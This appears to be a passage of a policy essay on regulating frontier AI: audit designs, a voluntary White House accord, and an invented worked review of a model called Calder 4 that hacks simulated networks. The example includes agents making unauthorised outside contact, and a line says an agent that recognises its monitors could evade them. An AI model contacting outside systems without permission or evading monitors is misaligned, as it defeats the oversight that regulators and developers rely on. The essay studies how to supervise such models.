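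Senior officials could halt a dangerous release, or even development or internal deployment, in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

The first phase of ARI's plan is its weak point because it needs many examiners whom the government has not hired. A shortage would put pressure on the official who decides when private verifiers are ready. ARI says this official should apply fixed criteria. Publishing the evidence for each decision would also make an early handover harder to hide.

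| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | The developer, from a list of licensed private regulators | The developer | The private regulator, with government oversight | The private regulator, if its licence gives it that power |
| Ball's private governance | The developer, if it opts in | The developer | The certifying body, with government oversight | Nobody, but a developer without a certificate gets no liability protection |
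| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, while verification is voluntary | The developer | — | Nobody under these two laws |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | — | — | — | — |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody chooses, since one body examines everyone | The industry | Undecided | Nobody at first; later, a model would need to go through the process before US deployment |
| ARI's blueprint | The government examines first; later the developer chooses one verifier and the government another | The government for its own examiners; developers for verifiers, through a central fund | The government | Senior officials in an emergency, then a court |

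A dash means that this comparison does not specify the detail. Of these designs, only ARI's lets the government assign a verifier and handle the fees, but it would be the slowest to start because it needs an act of Congress and new staff.

### Voluntary promises in 2026

Developers have made some voluntary commitments. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

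Embedded evaluators could see far more than an auditor who visits for a week. They could watch how staff use unreleased models, hear about an incident on the day it happens, and find out whether engineers follow the written rules. But like Boeing's checkers, they would work alongside the people they were checking. Under a voluntary promise, the company also chooses the evaluators, sets their access and can end the arrangement. The evaluators would be much more useful if an outside fund paid them and they could report a serious danger to officials without the company's permission. They still couldn't stop a release unless the company or the law gave them that power.

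The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is broader but less intrusive. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document asks for four layers of control:

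1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from both sets of reviewers.

Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company hires the fourth, the outside auditor. The board committee sees the auditor's report, but the accord gives officials no power to demand the report or to stop a release because of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though no court can enforce it. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to develop standards, which could later become law.

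*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the signatories to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* relays the White House's statement about the meeting.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
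|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor that starts work in early January may have little to audit against. If the board committee meets on the last permitted day, the auditor will have been in place for only a month, or a little longer if the company hired early, and the committee could easily be reviewing an audit plan instead of audit results. The commitment on the committee is also the weakest of the three, since a company that aims to hold a meeting but fails to do so has still honored it.

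Outsiders can check whether the companies meet the deadlines. By early January each company should be able to name its auditor, and journalists can ask who chose the firm, what else it sells to the company, and which models it may test. Without new legislation, the White House could also ask the companies to pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and send each report to the government's testing centre on the same day that the board receives it. A company could legally refuse, but it would have to explain why it preferred to pick its own auditor.

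## A worked example: one release from first notice to later checks

Calder is an invented frontier developer, and every number about it here is illustrative. Its new model, Calder 4, works by itself on long tasks, mostly writing software. The regulator in this example can examine a model before release, set conditions, and limit who may use it. No real regulator yet has these powers in full.

Calder gives notice 60 days before it plans to release the model. Officials then have 30 days for their review, counted from the day they have both a complete file and access to the finished model.

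| Day | Event | Review days used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calder gives notice | 0 |
| 22 | Calder delivers a file with a gap in it | 0 |
| 25 | Calder fills the gap and the clock starts | 0 |
| 43 | Officials pause the clock over a disputed test | 18 |
| 50 | The clock restarts | 18 |
| 60 | Calder's planned release date | 28 |
| 62 | Officials allow a limited release | 30 |
| 152 | Officials check the model again | — |

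### From notice to a complete file

When the notice arrives, the head of supervision can order a one-week check, order a full review, or wait for the finished model before deciding. Calder expects the model to work without help for three times as long as its predecessor, so the head of supervision orders a full review and assigns six examiners. Two will read records and interview staff, three will repeat tests, and one will look at how Calder already uses the model in-house. If the model turns out to be harmless, the full review will have caused a needless delay.

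On day 10 Calder asks the examiners to run their tests on its own computers instead of taking a copy of the model. They could insist on a copy, agree, or agree on certain terms. They choose the last and write:

> We grant this request because a second copy of the model would give thieves a second target. We will bring our own tests, decide when to run them, and keep complete records of the results. If anyone at Calder reads or changes a test before we run it, we will ask for a copy of the model.

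The concern about theft is reasonable. The American executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register, also makes government access subject to rules on cybersecurity, confidentiality and untrustworthy insiders. But the choice makes the examiners somewhat less independent, because Calder controls the machines and can learn what the examiners are most interested in.

The file Calder delivers on day 22 has no list of incidents from Calder's own use of the model. Officials return the file rather than start the clock and ask for the list later, because the published requirements include the list and the examiners need it to decide what to test. Calder supplies it within three days, so the delay is short.

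### The disputed test

Calder reported that the model broke into a simulated company network, without expert help, in 3 of 40 attempts. The examiners repeat the test and the model succeeds in 14 of 40. Calder objects that the examiners' version of the network had a password in a file the model could read. The examiners point out that Calder stopped each of its own attempts after an hour.

Officials could accept Calder's figure, use their own, decide without settling the dispute, or pause the clock. They pause it for seven days, because only Calder can supply the full records of its attempts and the original files for rebuilding the network. The pause slows the review. The dispute also makes the process somewhat less responsive, because the published test method did not specify how long an attempt could last.

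When the clock restarts, two examiners who had no part in the first test run 40 new attempts of up to eight hours each, on a network without the password. The model succeeds in nine. Each side was partly right, because the password had raised the examiners' score and the one-hour limit had lowered Calder's. With only 40 attempts, the true success rate could still plausibly be from 11% to 38%.

Using different examiners avoids a weakness in the real American framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covering a model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments. A second check would take extra time, but it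 seems worth it, at least for a disputed result.

On day 55 Calder makes a second request. It has announced the release for day 60, and it wants to give the model to everyone that day while the tests continue. Officials could agree, offer a limited release on day 60, or make Calder wait. They write:

> We refuse this request. The new attempts to break into the network are unfinished, and their results could change our view of who should have the model. An announced date is not evidence that a model is safe. We will decide by day 62, or sooner if we finish early. Calder may ask a senior official outside the team to review this refusal.

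The refusal adds two days. It barely reduces responsiveness in the sense of predictability, because under the published rules a pause moves the deadline.

### A limited release with two conditions

On day 62 a panel of senior officials can allow a general release, allow a limited one, extend the review once, or refuse. It chooses a limited release, which lets Calder give access to the model to 40 organisations that have their own security staff. The model can break into some networks by itself, but nobody knows how well it would do against a real network that people are defending. More days of the same test would not answer that. If something goes wrong, Calder can withdraw the model, because it stays on Calder's computers.

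The panel has evidence for this last point because examiners watched Calder turn off every running copy in a drill the day before. California's recommendations would require developers to have verified shutdown procedures for their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The release has two conditions:

1. An older model answers any request for help with breaking into computers, unless the customer has shown that it has permission to test them.
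2. Calder monitors every agent that runs for more than an hour, including agents doing Calder's own work, and reports any unauthorised contact with an outside computer within 24 hours.

The second condition covers internal deployment because an agent inside Calder could do the same damage as one working for a customer. Reuters reports that the internal controls companies promised under the White House accord have a similar purpose.

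A limited release gives 40 organisations a model whose abilities are uncertain, which is less careful than withholding it, and makes everybody else wait. Officials could also favour certain companies, which would make the regulator less independent. The regulator therefore publishes its criteria for choosing the 40, which the American framework does not do. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

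The panel's letter gives the test results, the reason for each condition, and what Calder must do to end the limits. In June 2026, a US government letter made Anthropic suspend two models, but the company said the letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Without such details, a developer can only guess what to fix.

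### The check after 90 days

Three examiners return on day 152 and spend a week at Calder. They try 300 ways to get hacking help despite the first condition, and four work. Calder blocks those four, though a patient attacker would probably find another. The logs also show two occasions when an agent contacted an outside computer without permission. Calder reported one within three hours and the other after six days, because the alert went to a mailbox that nobody read at weekends.

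Officials could lift the limits now, keep them for another 90 days, or lift them once Calder fixes its reporting. They choose the third option because a late report will matter more when millions of people use the model. They send Calder a written finding with a two-week deadline. Calder passes a weekend drill on day 166 and releases the model to the public that day, with the first condition still in force.

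This choice has the biggest drawback of any in the example. The public gets the model 106 days after the planned date and 141 days after the review began. The earlier formula for review length supported a public wait of about 44 days for a staged release, or about 90 if a flaw could do ten times as much damage. Calder would have a fair complaint, especially if it already had a better model ready. The regulator could address the complaint by making the first check after 30 days, although that might be too early to discover the unread mailbox.

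### Staffing the reviews

A 30-day review has about 21 working days, so six examiners spend 126 person-days on it. Twenty such reviews a year take 2,520 person-days. If an examiner has 210 working days a year after holidays, illness and training, the regulator needs 12 full-time examiners. At the $300,000 per person assumed earlier, they would cost $3.6 million a year, about a ninth of the estimate for permanent teams at five developers.

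Twelve examiners is the minimum, because it allows no time for continuous monitoring, pauses or later checks. If two examiners stay on the case during a week's pause and three spend a week on the later check, each release needs 151 person-days, and 20 releases need more than 14 examiners.

Overlapping releases are a bigger problem. Twelve examiners make two teams of six, which would cover the average of 1.6 reviews in progress at any time (20 × 30/365). But if releases arrive at random, three or more reviews would need a team at once about 23% of the time. With a third team, there would be more reviews than teams about 9% of the time. The 18 examiners would then spend little more than half their time on reviews and could use the rest for horizontal examinations.

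### Scoring the regulator

After a year of such reviews, legislators will want to know whether the regulator is doing its job well. Six measures cover most of their reasonable questions, but officials could improve their score on any of them without doing better work.

| Measure | How officials could game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on time | Pause the clock often, or approve doubtful models on the last day | Publish the total days from notice to decision, and review last-minute approvals |
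| Files returned as incomplete | Return good files to gain time, or accept thin ones to keep the number low | Have an outsider read a sample of accepted and returned files |
| Findings past their due date | Set distant dates, extend them, or close findings without a test | Count from the original date and retest some closed findings |
| Decisions later reversed | Discourage appeals, or refuse to admit mistakes | Publish the number of appeals, and count voluntary corrections separately |
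| Serious defects found after release | Define "serious" narrowly, or avoid looking | Fix the definition beforehand and let outside researchers report defects |
| Agreement between independent reviewers | Show the second team the first team's answer, or send it only easy cases | Hide the first answer and choose the cases at random |

Even honest officials would have to interpret these numbers carefully. The Calder decision counts as on time, although it came 62 days after the notice and two days after the planned release. Lifting the limits on day 166 should not count as a reversal, because officials had new evidence. Counting it as one would give them a reason to leave restrictions in place.

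High agreement between reviewers can also mean very little. If two teams each approved 90% of releases at random, without reading the files, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an agreement rate of 85% would be only slightly better than chance. The regulator should publish the rate expected by chance next to the actual one.

People have often gamed official statistics. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, describes police forces that refused to record crimes or moved them into less serious categories because their chiefs demanded lower figures. In 2013 Britain's chief inspector of constabulary told a parliamentary committee that forces were manipulating their crime figures and that the only question was how much. Sparrow accepts targets for timeliness and accuracy in repetitive work, but he warns that too much pressure to meet deadlines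 makes the work less accurate. An AI regulator should therefore never publish the share of its decisions made on time without also publishing the share that had serious defects.

*Performance measurement by regulators* (2016), from Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, similarly recommends using several measures, because people may start to behave in unintended ways when one number is both a measure and a target. It also recommends combining "lag" indicators, which count what has already happened, with "lead" indicators, which give early warning. Defects found after release are a lag indicator, and they can lag by years. For example, the full scale on which British banks sold unsuitable payment protection insurance became clear only over time, and even the number of complaints was a poor guide, since complaints could be about old sales. Overdue findings are the closest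 to a lead indicator in the table.

Sparrow compares running an agency to flying a Boeing 737. A pilot has at least 50 kinds of information, and has to combine at least seven just to tell whether the aircraft is about to stall. No single dial measures how well the pilot is flying. Suppose an AI regulator makes every decision on time and has no overdue findings, but the share of files it returns as incomplete has risen from 10% to 40%. The first two results look excellent alone. Together with the third, they suggest that officials are returning files to delay the start of the clock, and perhaps setting easy due dates. But a new developer may have been sending in bad files, so someone has to read a few before blaming the officials.

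### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose the regulator has reviewed 20 releases and nobody has later found a serious defect in any of them. If each release has the same independent chance of failing, this record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, as with the 20 developer-years without an attack in the earlier discussion of risk scores. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the same reasoning for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Its formula for the 95% upper limit after *n* cases without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A regulator that let through one seriously flawed model in every 20, on average, would still have a clean record after 20 releases 36% of the time.

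The 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug-safety specialists often use a quicker method, the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of cases and gives 15% here. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. A clean record is still evidence against a high failure rate. If 30% of releases failed, 20 in a row without a failure would happen less than once in 1,000 times.

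But the calculation makes generous assumptions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that readers of a claim of "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI models. Some defects will go unnoticed, and there has been little time to find any in a model released last month. The releases are also not independent, because a developer may use the same safeguards in several models, and a trick that works on one would then work on all of them.

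| Clean record | Highest failure rate compatible with it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 independent releases, with every failure noticed | 14% |
| 20 independent releases, with half of all failures noticed | 28% |
| 20 releases so alike that they count as only five | 45% |
| 100 independent releases, with every failure noticed | 3% |
| 299 independent releases, with every failure noticed | 1% |

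At 20 releases a year, the regulator would need almost 15 years to reach the last row. By then, its early reviews would be almost irrelevant to current models. Legislators will learn more about whether the regulator is careful from planted faults and second reviews, which produce evidence every month, than from waiting for a disaster.

### Measuring harm that did not happen

A failure that the regulator prevents leaves even less evidence than one it misses. Sparrow defines success in controlling harm as spotting problems early and suppressing them before they do much damage. An agency that does this well will never show a dramatic fall in its figures, because they can fall that far only after a problem has grown out of control. If Calder's first condition stops a criminal from breaking into a hospital's computers, the hospital will not know.

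Agencies usually fill this gap by reporting how busy they are. *Puzzles of measurement* (Sparrow, 2008) lists counts of arrests, site visits and fines as examples, which show that officials work hard but not that anyone is safer. Sparrow thinks people who bear the cost of regulation have a right to see which harms it has controlled. An AI regulator that reported "20 reviews completed" would likewise be counting its own activity.

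His main remedy is to write a short account of each problem-solving project, following much the same steps as the procedure described earlier. The late report at Calder could lead to an account like this invented one:

1. **The signal.** A check at Calder found that the company had taken six days to report an agent's unauthorised contact with an outside computer. Examiners then found similar delays at two other developers.
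2. **The measure.** The team chose the share of incidents that developers reported within 24 hours, which was 50% at the start.
3. **The action.** It asked all five developers to search their logs and name a contact for alerts. This barely helped at weekends, so it began unannounced weekend drills.
4. **The result.** Reported incidents rose from four to 15 in the first quarter, as developers found old ones, and then fell to five. The share reported on time reached 90% after three quarters.
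5. **The closure.** The team disbanded after the share had stayed at 90% for two more quarters. One examiner still runs a drill every year.

When most of a harm is hidden, a regulator often has to get more of it reported first. The rise from four to 15 may therefore be progress, although it would look like failure on a scorecard that counted incidents. In one of Sparrow's police scenarios, calls about domestic violence rise sharply while killings fall by a third, which may mean that a campaign is working. Sparrow adds in *Invisible harms* (2010) that some harms stay hidden because the people responsible study the detection system and work around it. An AI agent that recognises its monitors could do the same, so a fall in reports is good news only if drills show that developers would still notice an incident.

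Project accounts can also help a regulator justify its budget. Sparrow (2012) asks how governments can justify steady spending on prevention when no catastrophe has occurred. In a quiet year, a regulator with several such accounts can show legislators what it found and stopped, even though it can't show them the disaster that was avoided.

The regulator writes these accounts about itself, so it can choose its best projects or take credit for improvements that developers would have made anyway. Publishing the list of projects and their measures at the start of the year would make failures harder to hide. The regulator could also test whether its own work made the difference by starting the weekend drills at two randomly chosen developers one quarter before the other three. With only five developers the comparison would be rough, but if reporting improved first at those two, the regulator would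 have better evidence than a guess about what would have happened without the drills.
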